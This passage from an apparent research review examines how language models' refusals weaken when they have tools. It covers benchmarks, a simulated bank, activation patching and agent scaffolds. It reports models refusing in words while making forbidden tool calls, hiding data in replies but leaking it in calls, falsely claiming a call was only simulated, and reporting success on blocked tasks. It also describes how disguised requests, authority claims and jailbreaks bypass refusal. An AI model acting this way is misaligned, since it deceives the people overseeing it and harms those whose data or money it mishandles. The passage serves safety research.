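| GPT-OSS-20b | 85.2% | 45.0% | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76.9% | 46.3% | 30.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 69.9% | 10.9 (before rounding) |

A judge model found that the two versions had the same meaning in nearly all cases, but one can still be harder to recognise as harmful. A person shown a list of routine database operations might also miss that together they amount to fraud. The versions differ in vocabulary, in how concrete they are and in how openly they state the purpose, so the result reflects all of these differences together. It does not show the effect of giving the model tools while leaving the request unchanged.

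The differences between types of harm support this reading. Models complied with more than half of the tool-style requests involving fraud or discrimination, but they still refused most requests for hate speech. Fraud can be broken into steps that look like office work, but hate speech can't be disguised this way because the harmful words have to appear somewhere in the request or the output.

### A bank with a transfer limit

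In principle, the simulated bank of Yu and colleagues isolates the effect of tools better than any of these experiments. The model gets the same request, rules and system instructions with and without the ability to transfer money. The requests are ordinary banking instructions, and the experiment tests whether the model respects the $1,000 limit. Some requests describe the transfer as an internal adjustment. Others require arithmetic, cite an administrator's authority or stress an emergency.

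Yu and colleagues wrote 50 requests of each type, plus 50 plain ones, and ran all 250 in three conditions: without tools, in the blocking version of the bank, and in the permissive version. They tested two models, Llama 3.1 70B and the much smaller Mistral 7B, for a total of 1,500 runs. Anyone can download both models, but the researchers studied only their behaviour.

| Type of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
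|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but only Llama did. Mistral gave advice that broke the policy in up to 18% of text-only runs, and its violation rate for emergencies was the same with and without tools. Llama's violation rate with tools was lowest for emergencies, far below its rate for plain requests. Pressure to act therefore cannot be the main reason for the violations. Calling a payment an internal adjustment led to violations much more often, perhaps because it suggested that the limit did not apply.

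The wording stayed the same, so it cannot explain Llama's jump from 0% to 85%. Some of the jump may come from a change in what counts as a failure. A text-only model cannot make a transfer, so it fails only if it recommends breaking the rule, while a model with tools fails if it makes or attempts a forbidden payment. The experiment also tests whether models follow a spending rule in legitimate work, which is a different skill from recognising that a user means harm.

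Yu and colleagues also conclude that blocking hides many violations, because Llama completed violations on arithmetic tasks at half the rate it attempted them (41% against 82%). The rate may be exactly half simply because half the runs used a bank that blocked forbidden transfers. The reported sample of 100 matches 50 runs with the blocking bank plus 50 with the permissive one. If Llama broke the rule in 82% of runs with each bank, it would have completed 41 forbidden transfers with the permissive bank, which is 41% of all 100 runs. In that case, the choice of bank did not affect Llama's behaviour. Counting attempts is still the right way to judge a model behind a filter, because a count of completed transfers would miss the blocked ones.

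### The GAP benchmark

Cartagena and Teixeira kept tools available in every run and varied the system prompt instead. Their GAP benchmark tests six models with dummy tools in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field has seven harmful scenarios and two legitimate ones. Some harmful scenarios are plain requests for restricted data, while others add manipulation, such as a false claim of authority.

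The neutral system prompt contains only the instruction to use the available tools. The safety prompt adds instructions to check that an action is authorised before calling any tool, and to explain a refusal instead of proceeding. The encouraging prompt contains an instruction to call the relevant tools before responding. The experiment used two wordings of each request, three levels of enforcement and three repeats, and produced 17,420 usable runs. The table covers the harmful scenarios, and cells with three figures give results for the neutral, safety and encouraging prompts, in that order.

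| Model | Runs with no forbidden call (%) | GAP rate (%) | Runs with no tool call at all, neutral prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 / 95 / 74 | 2 / 1 / 4 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 / 73 / 16 | 21 / 7 / 28 | 22 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 / 57 / 24 | 4 / 5 / 8 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 / 38 / 50 | 4 / 7 / 1 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 / 64 / 25 | 8 / 6 / 9 | 19 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 / 60 / 15 | 7 / 4 / 8 | 14 |

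Even under the safety prompt, models refused in words but also made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. Every model did this at least once, and nearly half of the cases came from the legal scenarios. GPT-5.2 had the worst record under the encouraging prompt, where it refused in words 266 times but made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs, or about four in five. In some runs, GPT-5.2 blacked out sensitive details in its reply but put the real values in its tool calls.

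Because the refusal comes after the last tool call, the model in some of these runs may have fetched the records, seen what they contained and then declined to pass them on. That is still a breach if the query is forbidden, but it is better than exporting the data while claiming to refuse. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that the order of events does not always show which happened. In 167 of the 219 runs, the model made a single forbidden call and stopped.

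The benchmark shows that a refusal in an agent's final reply is poor evidence about what the agent did before writing it. It cannot show that tools reduced refusal, because nobody sent the same requests to the models in plain chat. The paper's title nevertheless states that text safety "does not transfer" to tool calls, and Gupta and colleagues describe the benchmark as showing that requests refused in chat often lead to unsafe calls. They added the missing chat runs in their own experiment, using models with downloadable weights.

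### How much the system prompt matters

Changing the system prompt moved the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 57 for GPT-5.2, with the other models in between. The models, tools and requests stayed the same, so only the prompt's wording could explain the difference. The 57-point change is nearly as large as the gap Kumar and colleagues found between GPT-4o in chat and in a browser. An experiment that gives a chatbot and an agent different prompts could therefore find a large "tool effect" even if the tools had no effect.

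Older models' refusal rates also depended on their instructions. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added two sentences telling agents to refuse malicious requests, GPT-4o's refusals rose from 48.9% to 82.6%. Asking it instead to reason about its tool calls before making them raised refusals to 61.7%. Jailbreaks, which are text designed to get around safety training, can make such instructions ineffective. With the refusal instruction, Mistral Large 2 refused 32.7% of direct requests but none of those placed inside a jailbreak.

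Naming a tool in the request mattered less. Cartagena and Teixeira wrote each request in two versions, one that named the tool and one that gave only the goal, and five of the six models showed no detectable difference. GPT-5.2's rate of safe runs was ten percentage points lower on average when the request named a tool. Naming the tool raised its rate of forbidden calls by 21 to 29 points in pharmaceuticals, finance and infrastructure, but lowered it by 19 points in employment. All of these runs had tools available, so we cannot use them to estimate how much naming a tool contributes to differences between chat and tool use.

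### Safe because it is careful, or because it does nothing?

Cartagena and Teixeira warn that Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads mainly by avoiding tools. Their evidence is that, under the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of harmful runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3.2. Runs without a tool call therefore account for 74 of Claude's 80 percentage points.

The scoring makes it harder to tell whether a model is cautious or just inactive. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that accesses sensitive data counts as forbidden, whatever the arguments. A model that looked something up before deciding whether to help would fail in the same way as one that called the tool to leak the data. This helps to explain why all six models look similarly unsafe once they call any tool.

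The overall rate can be misleading, as DeepSeek's results show. Its share of safe runs rose from 21% under the neutral prompt to 50% under the prompt that encourages tool use, whereas every other model's share fell. DeepSeek's share rose because it used tools less when told to use them more. The share of runs without any tool calls rose from 7% to 35%, and the average number of calls fell from 3.4 to 1.8. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain this decline in tool use. Among runs with at least one call, the safe share rose only from 14% to 22%.

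The safety prompt worked in much the same way. GPT-5.2 made no calls in 22% of harmful runs under the neutral prompt and 67% under the safety prompt. Among runs with a call, the safe share rose only from 11% to 15%. Not calling a tool is the right response to a harmful request, so this is an improvement, but a prompt that makes a model less likely to use tools could also interfere with legitimate work.

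### Blocking a call and discouraging it

The filter in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment did not detectably deter models from attempting forbidden calls, but it blocked those calls and removed private data from tool results. Under the neutral prompt, it reduced the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to private data appearing in the reply, by 6 percentage points for Claude and 31 for GLM-4.7.

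The filter had little chance to deter the model because the system prompt was the same whether the filter was on or off. A model normally learned about the filter only when it blocked a call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe. A fair test of deterrence would either warn the model in advance or count its attempts after the first block.

Models can also treat a filter as a reason to go ahead. In one run, Claude recognised that the prompt was trying to manipulate it into ignoring security policies and resolved not to go along. It then requested four production passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The filter blocked the requests, but without it Claude would have read all four. Models also seem to respond to blocks in very different ways. Cartagena and Teixeira saw some stop, others try again through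 different tools, and a few report success on tasks that the filter had prevented, but they have not yet measured how common each response is.

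## Which step lowers refusal, and what changes inside the model

Most comparisons between chat and tool use change the system prompt, the visible tools and the instruction to act all at once. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, researchers can add these one at a time, and can record and alter what happens inside the model as it reads a request. Rodríguez and colleagues at KU Leuven did both with eight such models.

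### Five conditions from chat to action

The experiment used harmful requests from AgentHarm in five conditions. The first is plain chat, and the second uses the agent prompt without tools. In the third, the model can see tools, but the user still asks for prose. The fourth is the same except that the system prompt includes a line about issuing tool calls. In the fifth, the user tells the model to use the tools. The visible tools are seven general ones, for actions such as sending email or transferring money, plus those the harmful task needs.

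| Refusal rate (%) | Plain chat | Agent wording, no tools | Tools visible | Tools visible, system prompt says to call them | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
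| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

All eight models refused less when instructed to act than in plain chat, but the size of the drop varied. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B both refused 94% of the time in plain chat. With tools and the instruction to act, Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% of the time and Gemma-4-12B 78%.

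Agent wording alone had little effect on refusal. Refusal rose by about 8 points in Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, fell by 2 in gpt-oss-20b and did not detectably change in the other five models. The Llama results are hard to interpret because agent wording also raised Llama-3.1-70B's refusals of harmless requests from 25% to 66%, and the model gave no reason for most of them. The prompt describes tools that are not available, so the model may have been declining tasks it could not do. Such refusals could hide a greater willingness to comply with harmful requests. The Qwen and Gemma models did not refuse harmless requests noticeably more often, so the finding that agent wording has little effect is firmer for them.

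Refusal fell in every model once tools became visible, even though the user was still asking for prose. Visible tools account for 23% to 62% of the total fall, or 35% to 88% if the system prompt also says to call them. The user's instruction to act added less than 4 points to the fall for Llama-3.1-70B but more than 43 for Qwen3-32B, so the step that lowers refusal most depends on the model. However, Kumar and colleagues found that dummy tools barely changed refusal in the models they tested, which were mostly commercial and may have had more safety training with tools.

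### How far to trust the refusal rates

Without tools, a judge model reads the reply to score it. With tools, a program checks whether the model called a function that the harmful task needs. This check would miss harmful prose written without such a call, which would make the fall in refusal look too small. The check can also be too strict, because the first function in a harmful task may be harmless. For example, one request asks the agent to book a hotel and then email clients about where to collect their drugs. The hotel search is on that task's list of functions, so an agent that searched for hotels and then refused to write the emails would count as having complied.

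Rodríguez and colleagues also let the tasks run over many turns, with a somewhat different prompt and set of tools. Llama-3.1-8B ended 32% of these runs with a refusal, compared with 7.5% after a single turn on the same requests. The other seven models' rates changed by about 7 percentage points or less. Stopping after one turn therefore probably explains part of Llama-3.1-8B's low single-turn refusal rate, and affects the other models' results less.

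The chat figures are also uncertain. A second judge model re-marked 40 chat replies per model, and its marks matched the first judge's on 95% of replies for two models but only 68% for Ministral-3-8B. The researchers switched reasoning off wherever a model allowed it, so the table mostly describes models that answer or act without reasoning first.

A smaller test on privacy used the same system prompt throughout. The prompt prohibited disclosing third parties' private information to unauthorised recipients, and 250 requests asked the model to do so. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of them in chat and 0.4% when told to use a messaging tool. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell from 86% to zero. The rates for the two Gemma-4 models fell by only 8 and 11 points, and gpt-oss-20b's 4-point fall could be due to chance. A change of system prompt cannot explain these gaps, but the change of scoring rule could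 still contribute to them.

### Refusal directions and activation patching

As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for a direction in these numbers, meaning a weighted combination of them that tracks something of interest. To find a refusal direction, they usually run the model on many harmful and many harmless requests, average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other:

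r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

score of a request = h · r / ‖r‖

Here h is the list of activations for one request, and the score measures how far it lies in the harmful direction. Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Only the first average differs between the groups, so the score is the first activation, and a request with activations (2.4, 5) would score 2.4.

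*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) made this method popular. Removing the direction from a chat model's activations largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found that each had its own direction, although pushing a model's activations along any of them had a similar effect on how often it refused. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing.

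Papers use the term "refusal direction" for two different things. Rodríguez and colleagues use it for the difference between harmful requests that the model refused and those it went along with, and they call the difference between harmful and harmless requests a "harm direction". Pan and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues use "refusal direction" for what Rodríguez and colleagues call the harm direction. The two directions largely point the same way in the models where researchers could measure both, but they are not identical.

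A direction can predict what a model does without causing it. To test for a cause, researchers use activation patching, which means overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from another and watching how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves an activation from the Eiffel Tower run and inserts it at the same place in the Colosseum run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the sentence names.

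The same method works for refusal. Suppose the first number in the two-number model is 2.4 for a request in chat but 1.1 for its version with tools. The researcher sets that number back to 2.4 during the run with tools. If the model no longer makes the unsafe call, the lower number helped cause the call. If the model still makes it, something else must be involved, perhaps in the numbers that the patch did not change.

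### Harm stays readable, but refusal takes more of it

Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether models refuse less with tools because they no longer recognise that a request is harmful. They measured how well the harm direction separates harmful from harmless requests using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A direction found in chat scored 0.81 to 0.95 on chat prompts and 0.76 to 0.91 on prompts with tools, so the models still largely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when they had tools.

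Tools changed the link between a request's harm score and refusal. In chat, models refused harmful requests at almost any score, but with tools they mostly complied at low scores and began to refuse only at higher ones. For the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat, depending on the model. The gap was smaller for the highest-scoring third. In five of the eight models, the score at which refusal in chat would drop to 50% was below the score of any harmful request tested, whereas with tools it was within the range of those scores in all eight. On this account, tools raise the level of harm at which a model refuses. Attacks also overcame refusal more easily with tools than in chat.

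With the low threshold for refusal in chat, the eight models also refused between 23% and 61% of the harmless requests, counted the same way. Some of these refusals may be about missing tools, since the requests ask for actions that a model can't take in chat. But some of the caution that disappears when models are given tools may have been excessive.

In seven of the models, harm scores fell for 81% to 100% of requests when tools were added. But the activations also moved about as much along random directions, so tools seem to shift the model's whole internal state, not only its representation of harm.

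The researchers then identified which neurons, the small units within a layer, contributed more to the harm score in chat and which contributed more with tools. They disabled each group by fixing its neurons' activations at their averages for harmless requests. Disabling the chat neurons lowered the harm score more in chat, and disabling the tool neurons lowered it more with tools. This held in seven models but not in gpt-oss-20b, which uses only some of its parts to process each word piece. So the seven models use partly different neurons to register the same harm in the two settings. The experiment measured the harm score and not refusals, so it does not show that this difference causes the lower refusal rate.

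### The format of the schema

Pan and colleagues investigated which aspect of visible tools matters. They took one direction from chat and measured how well that direction separated harmful from harmless requests as they added parts to an agent prompt.

| AUROC of the chat direction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat, padded to the agent prompt's length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
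| With role description | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| With tool instructions as well | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| With tool schemas as well | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same, schemas rewritten as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Same, schemas filled with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The tool schemas caused most of the drop in refusal, and prompt length explains little of it. Rewriting the schemas as plain text reversed most of the drop, although the model could still read what every tool did. Nonsense schemas that described nothing useful lowered refusal almost as much as real ones. The machine-readable format therefore seems to matter more than the knowledge that a harmful action is possible. Pan and colleagues suggest that models have seen this format followed by a tool call so often in training that it has become a cue to act.

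They also tested whether the format affects behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, they measured how the activations for harmful requests change when a schema replaces the plain-text description, then subtracted that change while the model responded to a full agent prompt. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful calls fell from 95% to 45%. When they subtracted twice as much, 77.5% of the outputs became unusable. The format therefore contributes to the harmful calls, but subtracting the change in activations is too crude a way to remove its effect.

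A further comparison suggests that the format matters less in some commercial models. Each model judged whether a request was safe before acting on it, given either the original schemas or the plain-text versions. The plain text raised refusals from 6% to 72% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 37% to 73% in Qwen3-8B, but only from 70.5% to 79.5% in Gemini 3.1 Flash. In GPT-5.4-mini, refusals fell from 66% to 57%.

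### Restoring the signal

Gupta and colleagues tried to reverse the change inside the model with activation patching. They first measured how often refusal fails to carry over from chat to tool use, using 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request has matched versions for chat, for tool use, and for tool use with added pressure, such as a claim to be a senior physician with override access. Reasoning was off, as in the KU Leuven experiment. The last column of the table comes from the patching experiment.

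| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Conditioned divergence | Conditioned divergence, with pressure | Unsafe calls removed by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 66% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 35% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 23% | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 11% | 90% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 34% |

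Of the requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe call in the matched run with tools. Pressure clearly raised this share only in Qwen3-14B and Mistral-7B. Some of the divergence between chat and tool runs may come from the prompts' wording, since only the tool prompts name specific tools. Explicit safety reminders in the system prompt cut Gemma-3-27B's divergence from 25% to 3%, but Qwen3-14B's only from 63% to 39%.

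Based on the averages published by Gupta and colleagues, all five models made unsafe tool calls less often on requests they had refused in chat than on requests they had not, so some of the caution carries over. Llama-3.1-70B made unsafe calls on 23% of the requests it had refused and on about 48% of the others. For Qwen3-14B, the figures are 52% and about 62%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that refusal in chat does not predict safe tool calls, which is true when comparing models but less so when comparing requests to one model.

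When tools were present, the score along the refusal direction fell in four of the five models and did not change detectably in Llama-3.1-70B. A lower score predicted an unsafe call in every model, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. On harmful requests, 73% to 100% of the runs with a tool call were unsafe, so predicting an unsafe call is close to predicting whether the model will call a tool at all.

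The researchers then patched each run that had tools, setting the score back to its value in the matched chat run. In four of the five models, this removed only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls. Most of the runs that became safe did so because the model stopped calling any tool. Of the calls the patched models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The score seems to affect whether a model calls a tool much more than whether the call is safe.

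Gemma-3-27B seems to be an exception, since patching removed 90% of its unsafe calls, but the patch may have disrupted its tool calling in general. Nearly all of those runs ended with no call. The direction also may not represent refusal in this model. Removing a refusal direction entirely should make a model refuse less, but Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-14B refused more. Removing it also shouldn't change how the model continues harmless text. Only Command-R-7B's direction passed that check at the layer the researchers used, and in Gemma-3-27B no direction passed at any layer they tried.

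Pushing activations further along the direction had a similar drawback. In Mistral-7B, a mild push cut the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe tool calls from 27% to 17% without harming legitimate tool use. But a push strong enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed about 90% of calls on harmless requests.

### The call as a decision of its own

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, treat a model's decision to call a tool as a separate safety decision, made before the model sees what the tool returns. They gave seven open-weight models one tool, which fetches a web page. Each of 296 requests included the address of a real, relevant page and asked the model to use that page for a harmful purpose. Each request also had a harmless version, which asked for a summary of the same page.

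The seven models called the tool on 95% to 100% of the harmless requests and on 8% to 90% of the harmful ones, so they were able to withhold a call, but some did so far more often than others. When the models called the tool on a harmful request, a judge model rated 74.5% of the final answers as harmful, averaged across the models.

Making fewer tool calls did not guarantee safe answers either. Mistral-7B called the tool on only 8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, but gave harmful answers to 67%, the third-highest rate, mostly using knowledge from its training.

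To test which part of a request the models react to, Nawal and colleagues split 147 requests into a topic, such as a controlled substance, an operation, such as explaining how to produce it, and a detail, such as "step by step". They replaced the topic and the operation with neutral phrases or cut the detail, in every combination. Tool calls rose by 19 points on average when they neutralised the operation, compared with 8 when they neutralised the topic and 7 when they cut the detail. In a related test, they kept the harmful topic but gave the request a protective or educational purpose, and six of the seven models called the tool almost every time. The models therefore respond to what the user wants done, not just to alarming words. The rewritten requests also differ in vocabulary and in how natural they sound, so the 19 points do not measure the effect of harmful intent alone.

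In 33.6% of the harmful calls, the model wrote a refusal in the same turn. The share ranged from zero in Mistral-7B to 47% in Mistral-Nemo-12B. This share is calculated only over runs with a call, so it can't be compared with the GAP rate, which divides by all harmful requests. Fetching a web page does little damage by itself, and a model that fetches the page but declines to use it may have done nothing wrong. The same pattern is more serious with other tools. Gupta and colleagues report a run in which a user claiming to be a company's general counsel asked Gemma-3-27B for a restricted legal file. The model replied that it had only simulated the call and would not execute it, but its output contained a real call for the file. Some of these contradictions may arise because a model writes a call as an illustration and the software treats it as an instruction.

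Nawal and colleagues also tested whether written refusal and tool calls are linked inside the model. They derived a refusal direction from text answers alone, then pushed the models' activations along it at the point where a model either calls the tool or doesn't. Compared with a random push of the same size, this lowered the call rate by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 33 in Hermes-3 and 6 in Llama-3.1-8B, but raised it by 12 in Qwen2.5-7B. Results for the other three models were unusable because their call rates were already at a limit or the random push changed them too much.

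Their last experiment bears on whether refusal training in text carries over to tool calls. They trained each model briefly on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with helpful answers, none involving tools. Harmful calls then fell by 20 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, while these models still called the tool on at least 95% of harmless requests. Refusal training in text can therefore transfer to tool calls. In the other four models, the training also damaged legitimate tool use, so a fall in harmful calls would be weak evidence of refusal. They trained each model only once, and another run might give different results.

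### A weaker signal or a higher threshold?

Rodríguez, Gupta, Nawal and their colleagues all find that refusal in text and restraint in calling tools are only loosely connected, and that the strength of the connection varies greatly between models. Gupta and colleagues and Pan and colleagues attribute the failures to tools weakening an internal signal that supports refusal. But according to Rodríguez and colleagues, the signal remains largely intact, and the model needs more of it before it refuses. Nawal and colleagues do not commit to a single mechanism.

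Part of the disagreement is about emphasis. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chat direction's AUROC fell from 0.95 in chat to 0.81 with tools in the KU Leuven experiment, and from 0.93 to 0.74 in Pan and colleagues' experiment. Rodríguez and colleagues say the information survives, while Pan and colleagues say it degrades, and both descriptions fit these results.

A weaker signal cannot fully explain the drop in refusals. Even at the same harm score, models refuse requests at different rates in chat and with tools. Restoring the score removed only about a third of unsafe calls or fewer in four of five models. Llama-3.1-70B's score did not detectably fall, yet with tools the model did not refuse 23% of the requests it had refused in chat. A higher refusal threshold with tools would explain the patching results, because a score high enough for refusal in chat would then be too low with tools.

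The threshold account has a weakness too, because it assumes that a given score means the same thing in chat and with tools. Rodríguez and colleagues found a harm direction in each setting, but the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.22 to 0.71, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. A single direction may therefore miss some of the harm signal in one setting. The account also doesn't identify what in the model raises the threshold.

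A visible schema may strengthen a general tendency to issue calls, which refusal then has to overcome. This would fit the strong effect of the schema's format and explain why patching and steering mostly changed whether models called a tool, not how safely they used it. None of these experiments tests the idea directly. A direct test would need to measure the tendency to call tools on harmless requests, then hold it constant while varying how harmful the requests are.

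In longer runs, refusal may also fall because tool results bury the original request, as Takehi and colleagues suggest. When they repeated the request and its image just before the final answer, the rate of failing to refuse fell by an average of 7.6%. The internal experiments described here stop at the model's first response, so they cannot detect this effect.

They also mostly study models with reasoning turned off. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in one reasoning model depended on both its activations and the reasoning it had written. A mechanism found without reasoning may therefore not work the same way in a model that reasons before it acts.

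## One benchmark, several scaffolds

Developers usually run safety tests on a bare model, then sell the model inside an agent. To find out whether the scores still hold there, Gringras kept the test questions fixed and changed only the scaffold. Two of the three scaffolds barely changed the average score. Few of the questions were harmful requests and none of the tools could do harm, which may explain why other experiments found steep drops in refusal when models received harmful tools.

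### Six models, four tests, four set-ups

The six models were DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, all in their February 2026 versions. Each received the same 2,617 questions in four ways:

- **Direct prompting:** the baseline.
- **ReAct:** a reasoning-action loop of up to five rounds.
- **Multi-agent:** the model answers, a second copy of it criticises the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy may revise once.
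- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each one separately and then combines the answers.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ (800 questions) describes a situation and asks about the people in it, to test whether the model relies on stereotypes. TruthfulQA (817) has questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. A sycophancy test (500) asks for the model's opinion after the user has indicated their own. The refusal test (500), drawn from XSTest and OR-Bench, has 125 harmful prompts that the model should refuse and 375 that only sound harmful, which it should answer. A judge model scored the refusal test, and a program scored the other three, which are multiple choice.

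Gringras registered the hypotheses, the main analysis and the two-point equivalence margin before collecting data, which limits the freedom to choose an analysis for its striking result. Gringras still changed parts of the plan. The registered sycophancy questions turned out to ask for facts about AI, so Gringras added questions that do test sycophancy and kept the old ones as a control. The analysis used 60,112 of the 62,808 answers collected. Most of the excluded answers were sycophancy answers from the wrong Gemini model, so Gemini 3 Pro has results on only three benchmarks.

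### Averages that cancel

The table shows the share of safe answers under direct prompting and how many percentage points each scaffold added or removed.

| Benchmark | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench (refusal) | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
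| All four pooled | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The pooled effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold fall inside the two-point margin. Map-reduce's pooled effect is 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. TruthfulQA alone accounts for roughly six of those points.

The multi-agent scaffold passes the equivalence test largely because a loss on BBQ and a gain on TruthfulQA offset each other. The loss on BBQ probably reflects too much caution, not more prejudice. When the passage left the answer open, models chose "unknown", the correct answer, slightly more often with a critic (98.6% against 96.8%). When the passage contained the answer, their accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% with a critic.

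ReAct's pooled drop comes entirely from the refusal test, where it lowered the score by 5.2 points and failed the equivalence test. This benchmark is the most relevant to whether agents refuse less, but its score combines two kinds of error. A lower score could mean that models complied with more harmful prompts or that they refused more harmless ones.

This combined score can be misleading. Map-reduce raised it, but apparently by making models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts less often. Three-quarters of the prompts are harmless, so a general fall in refusals raises the score. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1% of harmless prompts, down from 57.1% when asked directly, but Llama 4 correctly refused only 83.2% of harmful prompts, down from 94.4%.

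The pooled score is even less informative about refusal, since harmful prompts make up only about 5% of the questions. If a scaffold cut refusals of harmful prompts by 20 points and changed nothing else, the pooled score would fall by one point and still count as equivalent. So the result for ReAct is reasonable evidence that the scaffold does not change bias, truthfulness and sycophancy much on average, but very weak evidence about how it affects responses to harmful requests.

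### What the ReAct agent could do

The ReAct agent had three tools: a calculator, a text search that covered only the prompt, and a scratchpad for notes. None of them could bring in outside information, send a message or change a file. They were also little use for most questions, which helps explain why the models called a tool in only about 24% of runs.

The scaffold called the model again only after a tool call, so in the three-quarters of runs without one, the model read a prompt in the ReAct format and answered in one step. Gringras acknowledges that this resembles prompted reasoning more than a commercial ReAct agent with external search.

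The experiment also scored only answers, such as whether the model picked the sycophantic option, and not harmful actions, such as exporting patient records. Rodríguez and colleagues and others found drops in refusal mostly in runs where the model could see a tool for carrying out the harmful request or was told to use one. The ReAct arm had no comparable tool or instruction, so both findings can be true.

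### Models that move in opposite directions

The pooled figures also hide large differences between models. Changes are again in points, compared with direct prompting.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
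| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without Opus, the drop under map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, so Opus alone does not explain it. The small ReAct effect is no longer statistically significant if either Opus or Gemini is left out.

The sharpest contrast is on sycophancy. Under map-reduce, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell by 16.8 points for Opus, from 49.0% to 32.2%, but rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average across five models hardly changed.

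Opus and Llama 4 started far apart and ended close together. One possible reason is that map-reduce sometimes leaves the user's views out of the sub-questions each model writes. Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions about half the time, and Llama 4's about a quarter of the time.

| Resisted the user's opinion | Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 49.0% | 11.0% |
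| Map-reduce, views mentioned in sub-questions | 18.7% | 12.4% |
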